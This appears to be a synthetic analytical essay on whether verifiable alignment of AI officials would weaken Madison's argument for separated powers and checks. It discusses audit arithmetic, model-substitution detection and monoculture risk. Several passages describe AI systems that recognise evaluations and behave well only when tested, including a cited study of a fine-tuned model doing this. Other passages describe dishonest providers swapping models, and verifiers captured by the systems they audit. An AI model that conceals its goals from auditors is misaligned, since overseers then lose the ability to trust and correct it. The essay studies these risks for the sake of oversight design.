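# Would verifiably aligned AI officials remove Madison's case for separated powers?

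## What did Madison claim about officials, and what follows from it?

*The Federalist* is a set of eighty-five essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788, under the shared pen name Publius, to persuade New York to ratify the proposed Constitution of the United States. In number 51, published in February 1788, Madison explains why different people should make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them, and why each group should be able to obstruct the others. Reprints of the essay from the *New York Packet* give its author as "Hamilton or Madison", and historians argued for a long time about which of them wrote it. Most now credit Madison, as they do for number 57.

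Madison wanted power divided because officials are human beings, whose motives nobody can be sure of and whose judgement goes wrong. Some public bodies now let AI systems make or prepare official decisions, and researchers are looking for ways to inspect the goals of such systems. If they succeed, an AI official whose goals people could check would look, at first sight, like the kind of official Madison thought no country could count on having. Whether his case for dividing power would still apply depends on what exactly that case was, and the famous line about angels gives only part of it.

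### The angels who govern

Madison writes in *Federalist No. 51*, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." A population of angels would need no police or courts. He then writes, "If angels were to govern men, neither external nor internal controls on government would ..." In this second case, the people are as quarrelsome as ever and still need governing, and only the officials have changed. Good AI officials would create the same situation, so the second sentence is the one that matters for them.

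Madison concedes in this sentence that angelic rulers would need neither external nor internal controls. He seems to use "external controls" for the voters' power over the government and "internal controls" for the power its parts have over one another. So anyone who uses the sentence to argue that trustworthy AI officials make separated powers unnecessary has also argued, perhaps without meaning to, that nobody needs to vote on those officials or on whoever directs them. They may accept that. Or they may have some other reason for elections, but that reason might also justify keeping separated powers.

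The sentence is also only a conditional. If angels would need no controls, it does not follow that officials who fall short of angels do need them, still less that they need the particular controls in the American Constitution. Madison has to add premises to get there, and he spreads them over several essays. Numbers 10, 51, 55 and 57 together give roughly this argument:

1. A government must have enough power to control the people it governs, and whoever holds that power can turn it against them.
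2. Human officials have unreliable motives. Some of them will put private interest or ambition ahead of the public.
3. Human officials reason fallibly, and self-interest makes their reasoning worse.
4. Nobody can reliably tell good officials from bad ones before they take office, or make sure that good ones stay good once they are in it.
5. Elections restrain officials, but experience shows that elections alone do not restrain them enough.
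6. Officials who have both the power and a personal motive to resist one another will stop some of what elections miss.
7. Therefore a constitution should divide power among officials and equip them to resist one another, as well as holding elections.

This argument is a reconstruction. Madison never explicitly states premise 4, but the argument depends on it. If the public could identify good officials and keep them good, premise 2 would justify careful hiring and little else.

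### Bad motives and bad judgement

In Federalist No. 51, Madison describes rival offices as a way to make up for "the defect of better motives". He thinks the method is already familiar from private affairs and from the lower ranks of government, where people arrange offices so that each holder's private interest protects the public's rights.

The premise about reason comes from an earlier essay, *Federalist 10* (November 1787), in which Madison discusses faction. He defines a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the good of the whole. He thinks faction cannot be cured by giving everyone the same opinions, because people will form different opinions as long as their reason is fallible and they are free to use it. Their reason is also tied to their self-love, so what they want influences what they believe,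 and they can do wrong in good faith. Madison does not expect wise leaders to solve the problem either. "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm," he writes, and even when they are, a fair settlement often depends on indirect and remote considerations, which rarely outweigh what a party stands to gain immediately.

*Federalist 10* is mostly about citizens, and its cure is a large republic with many competing interests, where no single faction easily becomes a majority. Madison does not present separated offices as a cure for honest error, but officials are citizens too, and it would be odd to think that their reason improves on appointment. Using the fallibility of reason to argue for divided power is therefore a fair extension of Madison's argument.

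The two defects need different remedies. A selfish official with sound judgement does harm on purpose, and will often stop if he is penalised for it. An honest official with poor judgement does not know that he is doing harm, so penalties do little to stop him. He needs somebody else to look at the same question, preferably somebody who is not prone to the same mistake.

This leaves the word "angel" ambiguous. If an angel is only a being with good motives, Madison's sentence is too strong by his own standards, since well-meaning rulers could still blunder and would still benefit from correction. If an angel also judges well, the sentence is much more plausible, but evidence about an AI system's goals cannot show that the system is an angel, because it does not establish good judgment. *Federalist 55* hints at the same difficulty. *Constitutional Intelligence*, a 2023 essay on AI regulation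 in the magazine The American Conservative, discusses its line that an Athenian assembly filled with men like Socrates would still have been a mob. The individual characters of the members would not explain what went wrong in such an assembly.

### How ambition does the guarding

Madison considers dependence on the people the primary control on government. As he describes it in Federalist No. 57, frequent elections influence House members mainly during the two years before each vote, because members must "anticipate the moment when their power is to cease" and when voters will review how they used it.

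Madison says in Federalist 51 that experience has taught the need for "auxiliary precautions", meaning controls on government beyond its dependence on the voters. He begins with appointment. Each department should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Someone who owes his place to another official is unlikely to stand up to him. Applied strictly, this rule would have the people choose legislators, executives and judges through entirely separate channels. Madison allows an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, which the method of choosing them should secure, and because they hold their posts permanently and so soon lose any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

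Madison also argues that if the legislature could cut the salary of the president or the judges whenever they displeased it, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

Independence makes it possible for a department to resist the others, but its officers must also want to. Madison says "the great security" is to give the officers of each department both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes, and he wants to tie the officeholder's interest to the rights of the office, so that an attack on either hurts both. If a bill would move control of federal prosecutions from the president to a committee of Congress, for example, the president could veto it, and only two-thirds of both houses could override him. He would also have a motive to veto it, because the bill would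 shrink his own power. A public-spirited president and a vain, grasping one would both veto the bill, so this protection doesn't depend on knowing which kind is in office.

That last feature explains why premise 4 matters so much. Madison's device is meant to give tolerable results when nobody can know officials' motives, so the obvious challenge to it is a technique for discovering those motives.

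Madison thinks the controls have drawbacks and must be deliberately adjusted so that each branch's defences match the danger of attack. He considers the legislature the strongest branch in a republic, so he divides it into two houses elected in different ways and wants to strengthen the weaker executive. But he doubts that an absolute veto, which nobody could override, would be either safe or sufficient, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. The federal system adds another control by dividing power first between the state and national governments, then among separate departments within each.

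Madison's balance depends on ambition, which he assumed officials would have, so it is hard to apply to AI. A system that cared nothing for its own power would not abuse its office to gain more, but it would also have no personal motive to defend that office if an ambitious human elsewhere in the government tried to take it over. If selfless systems replaced the officers of one branch while people went on running the others, the balance might shift towards the people who still had ambitions, unless the designers gave the systems some other reason to resist.

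### What Madison did not assume

Madison did not think everyone was corrupt, though number 51 is easy to read that way. In *Federalist, no. 55*, published five days after the *Packet* printed number 51, he answers critics who feared that a House of Representatives with only sixty-five members would conspire against the country. He writes that he could not conceive that Americans would choose sixty-five or a hundred men bent on tyranny and then choose them again every second year. He also points out that the Congress that ran the Revolutionary War did not betray its trust, even though it was smaller than the new House would be, was not elected by the public at large, met in secret, and had sole charge of foreign affairs.

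Madison ends by saying that a "degree of depravity" in people calls for some distrust, but that other qualities justify "esteem and confidence", and that republican government presupposes these good qualities more than any other form does. If people were as bad as the most suspicious critics painted them, he argues, only despotism could restrain them. *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness*, in Law & Liberty, concludes from this passage that institutions are not enough and that Madison's republic also needs virtue. That seems right, and it means that better officials were always part of his plan, so someone who wants AI officials with good goals is asking for something Madison wanted too.

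Madison argues in *Federalist No. 57* that every constitution should aim first to obtain rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then to take effective precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. The second aim needs its own measures because good rulers can change. Newly elected representatives will feel some gratitude and affection towards the voters, but exercising power can erase those feelings, so he wants elections frequent enough to come before that happens. Similarly, a test before deployment could help show whether a government had obtained a good AI official. The government would need separate evidence of whether the official stayed good as its developers updated it or as it met cases unlike those in the test.

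Planning for bad officials without believing that all officials are bad goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (*Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, 1741), he calls it a just political maxim to suppose every man a knave, but admits that the maxim is "false in fact". He defends it by arguing that people behave worse in groups than alone, because a man's own party will approve of whatever serves the party. Hamilton later borrowed the maxim.

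### Separated powers, and checks between them

Separation of powers means that different branches make, execute and judge the law. Checks and balances are powers that let one branch block, review or remove the acts or officers of another. This report has not distinguished the two so far, and most writing on the subject doesn't either.

In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein divides the first of these into six prohibitions: the legislature may not exercise executive or judicial power, the executive may not exercise legislative or judicial power, and the courts may not exercise legislative or executive power. None of the six provides for a veto or an impeachment, and some checks even conflict with them, as when the Senate sits as a court to try an official whom the House has impeached. Madison accepted this mixture. In *Federalist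 47*, which Sunstein quotes, he reads the French jurist Montesquieu as allowing each department a "partial agency" in the acts of the others, and as objecting only when the whole of two powers ends up in the same hands. Madison called holding all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands belonged to one person or many, and even if the voters had chosen them. He made no exception for officials with good motives, which may be a sign that he had reasons other than distrust.

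The distinction matters because a government could weaken the separation of powers while keeping checks, or do the opposite. It could let a single AI system both write the detailed rules for a benefit and decide individual claims under them, but leave human judges free to overturn any of those decisions. Or it could use one system for rules and another for claims, and abolish appeals. Parliamentary countries such as Britain already join the legislature and the executive closely while keeping independent courts. Reducing checks and reducing separation are therefore different proposals, and evidence about an official's goals may support one better than the other.

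Sunstein also concedes that the six prohibitions rest on judgements about how institutions are likely to perform, and are not logical truths. He values the rule that Congress may define a crime but must leave prosecution to the executive, because a citizen then faces punishment only if two layers of government agree. But if the executive is lazy, corrupt or controlled by some private group, the extra layer may block laws that protect people, and may do more harm than it prevents. Sunstein does not think the United States should give up any of the six now. Still, if the case for them depends on how officials perform, new evidence about officials can in principle change it.

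### AI officials, alignment and verification

An AI official is an AI system that makes or carries out decisions of public authority, such as granting benefits, awarding contracts or enforcing rules. Many of the systems being considered for this work are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and then adjust through feedback. Nobody writes out their behaviour rule by rule, so nobody can learn their goals by reading the code. A system's goals are what its behaviour steers towards across many situations, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

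Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one party acts for another, whom they call the principal. An official's principal is the person or body it acts for and whose instructions it follows. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the economics of that relationship, along with the common law of agency, to AI systems that act on their own. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what it is meant to pursue. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes a definition from Ngo and colleagues: the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. That works as a general description but is too loose for an official. A system that decides disability claims might be called aligned because it matches the aims of the legislature that passed the statute, of the minister who wants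 to cut spending, or of the company that built the system.

Verification means gathering evidence that a system has the goals claimed for it. The evidence can come from the system's behaviour, its training records or the model's internal workings. Voters in 1788 could judge officials only by their behaviour, as known from reputation and past service, which is the kind of record Madison cited for the wartime Congress. The developer of an AI system can also test the same system in thousands of invented cases, including ones where misconduct would benefit it, and study the calculations inside the model as it works. None of this amounts to proof, and a system can be more or less well verified.

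The phrase "verifiably aligned" thus combines two claims: that a system has the goals it should have, and that people can find out what its goals are. Either can be true without the other. If a system had the right goals but nobody could show it, Madison's argument would apply unchanged, because the public could no more confirm its goals than those of a human candidate. Good evidence that a system was badly aligned would be useful mainly as a reason not to appoint it. Alignment bears on the premise about motives, and verification on the premise that nobody can tell good officials from bad, but neither bears directly on the fallibility of reason.

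Several writers have applied Madison's ideas to AI. The American Conservative adapts his line about angels, arguing that an angelic AI would need no governance, but that nothing man-made is angelic, and neither are the experts who would oversee it. Micha Elsner, in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024), compares AI systems made up of many agents with states, which also combine many minds to do what no single person could. Elsner argues that checks and balances help explain how constituents' preferences restrain a state, and warns that computing could reduce the number of people who take part in its decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar worry that AI could end governments' dependence on people, which is part of why governments serve them. Even a totalitarian state must now recruit guards. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), language models played characters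 with human traumas, fears and ambitions, and constitutional rules reportedly did much to align the simulated societies they formed. This is some evidence about how rules restrain flawed agents, but not about agents known to be free of those flaws.

The American Conservative denies that AI could be an angel, which is reasonable for any system in use today, but it doesn't address what would follow if people had good evidence that a particular system came close. In Federalist No. 57, Madison ended his list of safeguards by admitting that they might all fail, and asked whether they were not still the most that "human prudence can devise". Verification would be a safeguard he did not have. Would an official that passed verification still need Madison's controls, given that the test might be wrong or might be controlled by the people it was supposed to restrain?

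## What would have to be verified, and how much doubt could remain?

The two claims in the phrase "verifiably aligned" break down into seven conditions, and a government could be right about six of them and wrong about the one that matters. Take a system that decides disability benefits and another that chooses between bids for public contracts. To call either of them verifiably aligned, the government would need all of these to be true:

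1. People know what the system's goals are. Auditors can tell whether the benefits system aims at correct decisions or at decisions that nobody appeals, although the two look alike in most cases.
2. The goals are the right ones. A procurement system might openly and reliably seek the lowest price when the statute also asks for safe buildings.
3. The goals stay the same under power, pressure and new situations. A system that handled small contracts well still does so when it controls a whole department's budget and a minister's friend is bidding.
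4. The copy at work is the copy that passed. The company that hosts the benefits system has not swapped in a cheaper model.
5. Verification covers later updates. When the developer retrains the system after a change in benefits law, somebody audits it again.
6. The verifier is honest. The firm that audits the procurement system does not hope to win contracts from it.
7. Outsiders can confirm all of this. A claimant's lawyer or an opposition legislator can check it without taking the ministry's word.

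Whether the goals are the right ones depends partly on whose aims should count, and no test of the system can settle that. The other conditions are matters of fact, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another. If all seven conditions were independent and each were 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them held would be about 93%.

### What a test of behaviour leaves open

Suppose a benefits system decides every test case correctly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, concludes that more than one set of goals could have produced that result if the system's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way. A system that always applies the statute and one that applies it only when the cases look like test cases will give identical answers in the test. The tester can narrow the possibilities to systems that behave well when tested, but cannot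 tell which of them is going into office.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, which means training it further on chosen examples. The resulting model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a system, but not how often developers produce one by accident. The argument also applies only to behavioural evidence. Santos-Grueiro thinks information from inside the model might distinguish the candidates, and does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless, since they still find many faults.

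Even a perfect audit covers only the model that was audited, so someone would also have to verify that this is the model in use. Someone who uses a model over the internet usually sees only the text it returns. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether that text is enough to detect a substitution. They trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four open models from the output of compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time, so it would probably catch a switch to a different model but might miss a switch to a compressed version of the same one. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the audited model.

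Special hardware could help confirm that an AI official is the same model that was audited. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running an audit inside a sealed area of a processor, which then signs a record tying the result to a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. A benefits claimant could later check that the system answering her had the same fingerprint. The prototype used a small model, ran it about a hundred times slower than an ordinary graphics processor would, and required everyone to trust the hardware's maker. The signed record also doesn't establish whether the audit itself was rigorous.

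Matching the model is not enough, because an operator can change how a system behaves without touching the model, for example by filtering its answers or adjusting the odds of particular words as it writes. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes that the signed record also cover those settings, with a tamper-evident log of every change. Updating the model changes its fingerprint, so the old audit no longer applies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a customer could check a provider's later training, and the answers that follow, by recomputing selected pieces in secure hardware. This would show the customer that the provider did the promised training, but only a fresh audit could address whether that training altered the system's goals.

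Most members of the public could not do any of this themselves. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many methods need privileged access that outsiders to a hosted service lack. Its own method uses output that any user can see, but relies on a trusted auditor who holds secret test material. The public would still have to trust someone, though trusting the auditor instead of the provider may be an improvement.

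### The doubt that remains after a pass

Residual doubt is the probability that a system has the wrong goals despite passing verification. An example shows how large this probability might be and what it depends on, using invented figures that are not estimates of how any real audit performs.

Suppose 5% of candidate systems have a wrong goal, and that an audit catches 90% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 500 are bad and 9,500 are sound. The audit passes 50 of the bad ones and 9,025 of the sound ones, so 50 of the 9,075 systems that pass are bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer directly:

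Residual doubt = (0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55%.

The audit has cut the doubt from 5% to a little over 0.5%. Few governments could claim that their vetting of people reduces doubt as much.

Now suppose that bad systems recognise the audit half the time and pass whenever they do. When they don't, the audit still catches 90% of them, so its overall catch rate falls to 45%. It passes 275 bad systems instead of 50, and residual doubt rises to about 3.0%. The auditors might not notice, because the share of all candidates that pass rises only from about 91% to 93%.

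Suppose instead that the systems cannot recognise the audit, but there is a 10% chance that the people being checked have captured the verifier, who then passes everything. The residual doubt after a pass averages about 1.0% across the two cases. This average is a little misleading, because the doubt is still 0.55% if the verifier is honest, but remains at the original 5% if the verifier is captured, since a pass then carries no information.

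A second audit that is fully independent of the first would catch 90% of the 50 bad systems the first one missed, reducing the doubt to about 0.06%. If it has the same blind spots as the first, it would pass all 50 and leave the doubt unchanged. Real pairs of audits would fall somewhere in between. Two firms that both ask a model questions and grade its answers are not very independent, even if they have different owners, because a system that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

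All of this arithmetic assumes a known catch rate, the share of failures that an audit detects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes between the alignment people observe, the alignment an audit reports, and true alignment. If auditors know the catch rate, they can correct for missed failures by dividing the number they found by that rate. If they don't, the kind of audit the paper studies, which adds the failures it uncovers to those already known, gives only an upper limit on true alignment. The paper also warns that if audits get worse as systems grow, which is plausible for behaviour that survived because it evaded audits, reported alignment could stay flat while true alignment fell towards zero. A government that announced a residual doubt of 0.55% should therefore explain to the public how it arrived at its 90% catch rate.

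### Ten thousand posts and one model

Human and AI officials also differ in a way that residual doubt about a single system doesn't show, because the difference appears only when there are many officials. Suppose a government needs 10,000 benefits officers. It could vet 10,000 people separately, or it could audit one model and use it to fill all 10,000 posts. If the vetting is as accurate as the audit in the example, the expected number of bad officers is 55 either way.

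With separately vetted people, the actual number of bad officers would usually fall between 40 and 70. If all the officers ran on one model, there would be a 99.45% chance of no bad officers and a 0.55% chance of 10,000. Officials that run on the same model can all fail in the same way at the same time, which is called correlated failure. A party or a superior's order can also corrupt many human officials together, but it would be hard to corrupt every one of them in the same week.

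The difference matters because bad officers usually work among good ones. Fifty-five dishonest officers have 9,945 honest colleagues who may notice and report them, and a claimant refused by one of them can ask another officer to review the case. If the single model has a wrong goal and refuses a claimant, a second copy will probably refuse too. An inspector or appeal tribunal that runs on the same model might also share all of the official's faults, even if it is formally a separate branch.

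Computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each individual user than the alternatives and there is no sudden shock. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises the same concern about legal institutions, which might all miss the same extenuating circumstance. The probability that every decision-maker fails the same person matters most to someone who needs a second chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training models to account for that joint probability as well as each model's error rate.

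Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have overstated their case. In their main example, 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs. Ten will go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm, although sharing one may change which ten. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. It therefore fits procurement quite well, because a contract has one winner however many systems score the bids, but it fits disability benefits badly. Everyone who meets the legal test should receive those benefits, and an independent second review could help people whom the first wrongly refused.

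Hedden and Raghavan also argue that faults are easier to find and remove when every outcome traces back to a single algorithm. This is an advantage for AI officials. A government with one model could spend its whole audit budget on it, and a second independent audit would cut the chance of total failure from 0.55% to 0.06%. Once the government found a fault, it could correct it in all 10,000 posts at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 human officials.

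The government could also divide the posts among ten separately built models. If their faults were independent, the chance that at least one was bad would rise to about 5.4%, but each bad model would hold only 1,000 posts. The expected number of bad officials would again be 55, so the choice depends on how harm grows with the number who go bad together. If harm is proportional to that number, all three arrangements have the same expected harm. If it grows with the square of the number, perhaps because bad officials can cover for one another, the expected harm from one shared model would be about 180 times that from separately vetted people.

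### What a check is worth

Even when an official is sound, a check takes staff and time, and it sometimes blocks good decisions. Suppose an official with a wrong goal would cause a loss L if nobody stopped it, and a particular check, such as a right of appeal or a second signature, would prevent 80% of that loss. With a residual doubt of 0.55%, the expected loss without the check is 0.55% of L. The check is worth 80% of that, or about 0.44% of L. If L is $10 billion, the government should be willing to pay up to about $44 million for the check over the period in which the loss might occur.

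| Situation | Residual doubt | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, as first described | 0.55% | 0.44% of L |
| Bad systems recognise the audit half the time | 3.0% | 2.4% of L |
| 10% chance of a captured verifier | 1.0% | 0.8% of L |
| Second audit, fully independent | 0.06% | 0.05% of L |
| Second audit, same blind spots | 0.55% | 0.44% of L |

These values are upper limits on what a check is worth as protection against wrong goals, because a system with a wrong goal might never do its full damage. A check that also catches honest mistakes is worth more.

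The rule gives some support to both sides. A check that costs 0.1% of L is worth keeping after one audit but not, on these grounds alone, after two independent ones. Better verification can therefore justify removing a check, as defenders of verification hope. But the size of L matters as much as the doubt, and L differs enormously between offices. A clerk who awards small grants can lose a little money, whereas an official that directs a country's tax enforcement could ruin businesses, punish opponents, and perhaps interfere with the next election.

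### How much distrust should a constitution assume?

Multiplying a small doubt by a large loss bases constitutional design on averages. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*, argue that designers should assume worse behaviour than they expect on average, though they do not claim that most officials are selfish. In their example, a man asks about a builder's reputation and won't hire him if it is bad. But when the lawyer draws up the contract, the man assumes the builder is a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect against one.

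Verifying an AI official is like asking about the builder's reputation, and constitutional checks are like the contract. A good audit result would then be a reason to appoint the official but would be little help in deciding which powers to give the bodies that watch it. But Brennan and Buchanan add that whether a formal contract is worth drawing up depends on what it costs, and that the whole exercise matters less if people seldom act from self-interest. Audit results can therefore still bear on the need for checks. If the chance of a rogue official became small enough, it might be reasonable to go without them, just as the man might reasonably go without a contract to save the lawyer's fee.

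Their other main argument is that losses grow at an accelerating rate as behaviour gets worse, so a bad official does more harm than an equally unusual good official does good. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the highest profitable price and half charge the competitive price. A designer who assumes they all charge the price halfway between will underestimate the damage. In the standard model the loss grows with the square of the shortfall in output, so the halfway monopolist causes a quarter of the worst loss, while the real average is half of it. To get the right total, the designer has to imagine a monopolist who is worse than average. Brennan and Buchanan call this "quasi-risk aversion" because even someone indifferent to risk would do it.

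This is a good argument against describing 10,000 AI officials as "99.45% trustworthy" and designing for an official with that average character. No official has that character, because the model is either sound or unsound, and the loss if it is unsound may be disproportionately large. But the argument is not a reason to ignore probabilities. Once designers have estimated L honestly for the worst case, multiplying it by the doubt already accounts for the acceleration, so they should not add a further penalty for it.

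Two of Brennan and Buchanan's other reasons apply less well to AI. The first, taken from Thomas Hobbes, is that a few wicked people force everyone else to be suspicious, because nobody can tell who the wicked are. Verification is meant to show which AI systems can't be trusted. The second is that they expect public office to attract people who value power because, like a monopoly at auction, it goes to whoever expects to exploit it most. An AI system can be given an office without wanting it, though the people who choose the system may want that office very much.

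Adrian Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, replies to this tradition in *The Constitution of Risk*. One chapter, *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, gives the best version of the case for caution. If designers have no justified estimate of how many officials will be knaves, they might choose the rules with the least bad worst case. Vermeule cites the Antifederalist writer Brutus, who thought the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that could injure them. Under a rule like that, a 0.06% doubt counts the same as a 50% doubt, and no audit could justify removing a check because no audit brings the doubt to zero.

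Vermeule rejects that approach in the next chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, because precautions create risks of their own. A precaution may sacrifice some other good, as when a ban on a peacetime army leaves a country open to invasion. It may even cause the harm it was meant to prevent. His most striking example is the separation of powers itself, which may block reforms for so long that a frustrated public welcomes a dictator who promises to remove the obstacles. Vermeule says that the evidence for this, much of it from Latin America, is contested, and he calls the possibility remote. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of his book in the University of Chicago Law Review, notes how often he nevertheless returns to it. The example still supports his logical point that if both having a check and lacking it could end in disaster, a rule of avoiding the worst case cannot settle which to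 choose.

Vermeule recommends weighing the risk that a precaution reduces against the risks it adds, and he finds this view in *The Federalist*. In No. 41, Madison writes that people must choose "the greater, not the perfect, good", and that any power to do good includes discretion that its holder may abuse. Vermeule concludes that the best amount of abuse by officials is above zero, because preventing all of it would do more harm than good. It follows that some remaining doubt about an AI official would be acceptable too.

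He also reports an objection to Hume's maxim, that a constitution that treats officials as knaves may drive public-spirited people out of office and teach the rest to cheat. This objection has little force against checks on AI officials, because they do not resign when their records are inspected. It would still apply to the people who worked with them.

For a benefits system, Vermeule's approach probably favours fewer precautions and good remedies afterwards, since a tribunal can reverse a wrong refusal and order back payment. He describes American courts taking this approach when they allow an agency to investigate, prosecute and judge the same case, and ask whether the decision-maker was actually biased in that case. But remedies only work if someone can still apply them. An official that controlled the police or the government's payments might be able to prevent its own correction, so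 the case for precautions is much stronger there.

Even for such an official, a large L is not enough to justify a check, because a check on great powers can also do great harm. Suppose a legislative veto would prevent 80% of the loss from a wrong goal but add a 0.5% chance of an equally large loss by delaying action in an emergency. With a residual doubt of 0.55%, the veto prevents an expected loss of 0.44% of L and adds one of 0.5% of L, so the country would be slightly better off without it. If bad systems recognise the audit half the time, the veto prevents an expected loss of 2.4% of L and is clearly worth keeping. If the two cases seem equally likely, it prevents about 1.4% of L, and the country should still keep it.

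So Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning is closer to Vermeule's than their conclusions suggest. Both would have designers give full weight to the worst outcomes, and Vermeule insists that they give the same weight to the outcomes of the precaution. For an official with very large powers, a doubt of half a per cent is too large to ignore, and uncertainty about the audit makes it larger. That favours keeping checks, especially those that do little damage if the official turns out to be sound. For instance, a power to suspend the official and reverse its orders need not slow its response to an emergency, whereas a rule requiring consent before it acts would.

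## Why might verified goals justify fewer checks?

U.S. senators question a federal judicial nominee before they confirm her, and she can then keep her post for life unless Congress impeaches and removes her. Universities do something similar when they grant tenure. In both cases, an institution chooses someone carefully and then gives up most of its power to punish her, because it expects her to do the work well for her own reasons. A government that could verify an AI official's goals might know more about its appointee than senators know about any judge, so it might reasonably supervise that official less.

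### Choosing good officials and punishing bad ones

Voters can get good conduct from a politician by threatening to remove him if he does badly, or by choosing someone who would behave well without the threat. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) defines one person as accountable to another if he has a duty to act for her and she can reward or punish him for how he does it. But he thinks elections often work better as a way of choosing good politicians than as a threat.

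Suppose voters resolve to remove any mayor who lets the roads decay. If the roads decay but the mayor seems more honest than her challenger, voters who care about the next four years will keep her. If she foresees this, the threat of removal gives her little reason to mend the roads. Threats also achieve little when voters can hardly see what politicians do, or can't tell whether it serves the public. Fearon considers selection a better account of elections than punishment when voters are in that position and candidates differ in ways that voters can detect. But punishment and selection do not always conflict. If candidates differ mainly in whether they shirk when nobody is looking, voters who remove a shirker both punish him and choose better.

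Both conditions could hold for AI officials. Overseers would struggle to judge millions of decisions, and verification would help them tell good systems from bad. Threats would also work less well than they do on people, because an AI system has no salary or career to lose. Its developer can retrain it after a bad decision, but that is more like replacing the official than deterring it. So a government that employed AI officials would have to rely mostly on selection.

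*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models how selection and the threat of replacement work together over many elections. Some politicians always make an effort, while others shirk if it pays. Voters watch the incumbent's performance and decide whether to replace her. When conditions favour incentives, some outcomes have lasting effort and others have lasting shirking. When conditions don't favour incentives, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and selection matters more than incentives. AI officials look more like the second case, which gives a government a reason to stop relying on penalties. But it gives no reason to give up the power of removal, because voters in this model select by watching incumbents and replacing them.

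### When the principal can leave the agent alone

The political theorist Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, gives two conditions under which a principal should choose an agent carefully and then largely leave him alone. The agent must already want, for his own reasons, to act much as the principal wishes. The principal must also have good information about those reasons, or about past conduct from which she can infer them. These conditions are almost exactly the two claims in "verifiably aligned", that the official has the right goals and that people can find out that it has them.

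Mansbridge calls a representative of this kind "gyroscopic" because, like a gyroscope, he sets his own direction. Voters control the legislature by choosing its members, and do not try to change what he does once he is in office. She compares him to a racehorse that wants to run, which is a better bet than one that runs only when whipped. In the pure case, voters need no control over him after the election, though she adds that no real case is pure.

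Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues that the more likely a principal and agent are to share objectives, the more efficient it is to spend resources on selecting the agent instead of monitoring the agent afterwards. She thinks selection works best for agents who face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. An official directing earthquake relief fits that description. Requiring approval for each decision would slow her down, and a reviewer a year later might not be able to tell whether she had chosen well.

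Mansbridge describes other drawbacks of monitoring. Officials who must document every step have less time for their actual work. Negotiators who speak in public try to impress their supporters and avoid admitting that the other side has a point. Documentation might take less time away from an AI official's work, since it can write records with very little effort, although somebody still has to read them.

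Mansbridge would keep some monitoring even for good officials. She wants enough to stop a system based on integrity from breaking down, which she thinks is often not very much. She prefers letting citizens report wrongdoing they come across, which political scientists call fire alarms, to continual inspection, which they call police patrols. She adds that even perfectly public-spirited officials would make mistakes, because they would not always know local conditions. For a benefits system, her approach would favour fewer routine inspections, but claimants would still need somewhere to complain and the government would still need the power to replace the system.

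### The ally principle

Economists and political scientists have a more formal version of the same idea, the ally principle: a principal should delegate more to agents whose aims are closer to her own. A simple model of the usual kind shows why. A legislature wants a stockpile of vaccine that exactly meets demand. If it fixes the number of doses by statute, before anyone knows the demand, it will typically be wrong by 3 million. A health official will know the demand when she decides, but she prefers to hold *b* million doses more than the legislature wants. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the comparison is:

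Expected loss if the legislature decides = 3² = 9

Loss if the official decides = *b*²

The legislature should delegate if *b*, the number of extra doses the official wants in millions, is less than 3. An official who wants 1 million extra doses causes a loss of 1. One who wants 4 million extra causes a loss of 16, so the legislature would do better to write the number of doses into law.

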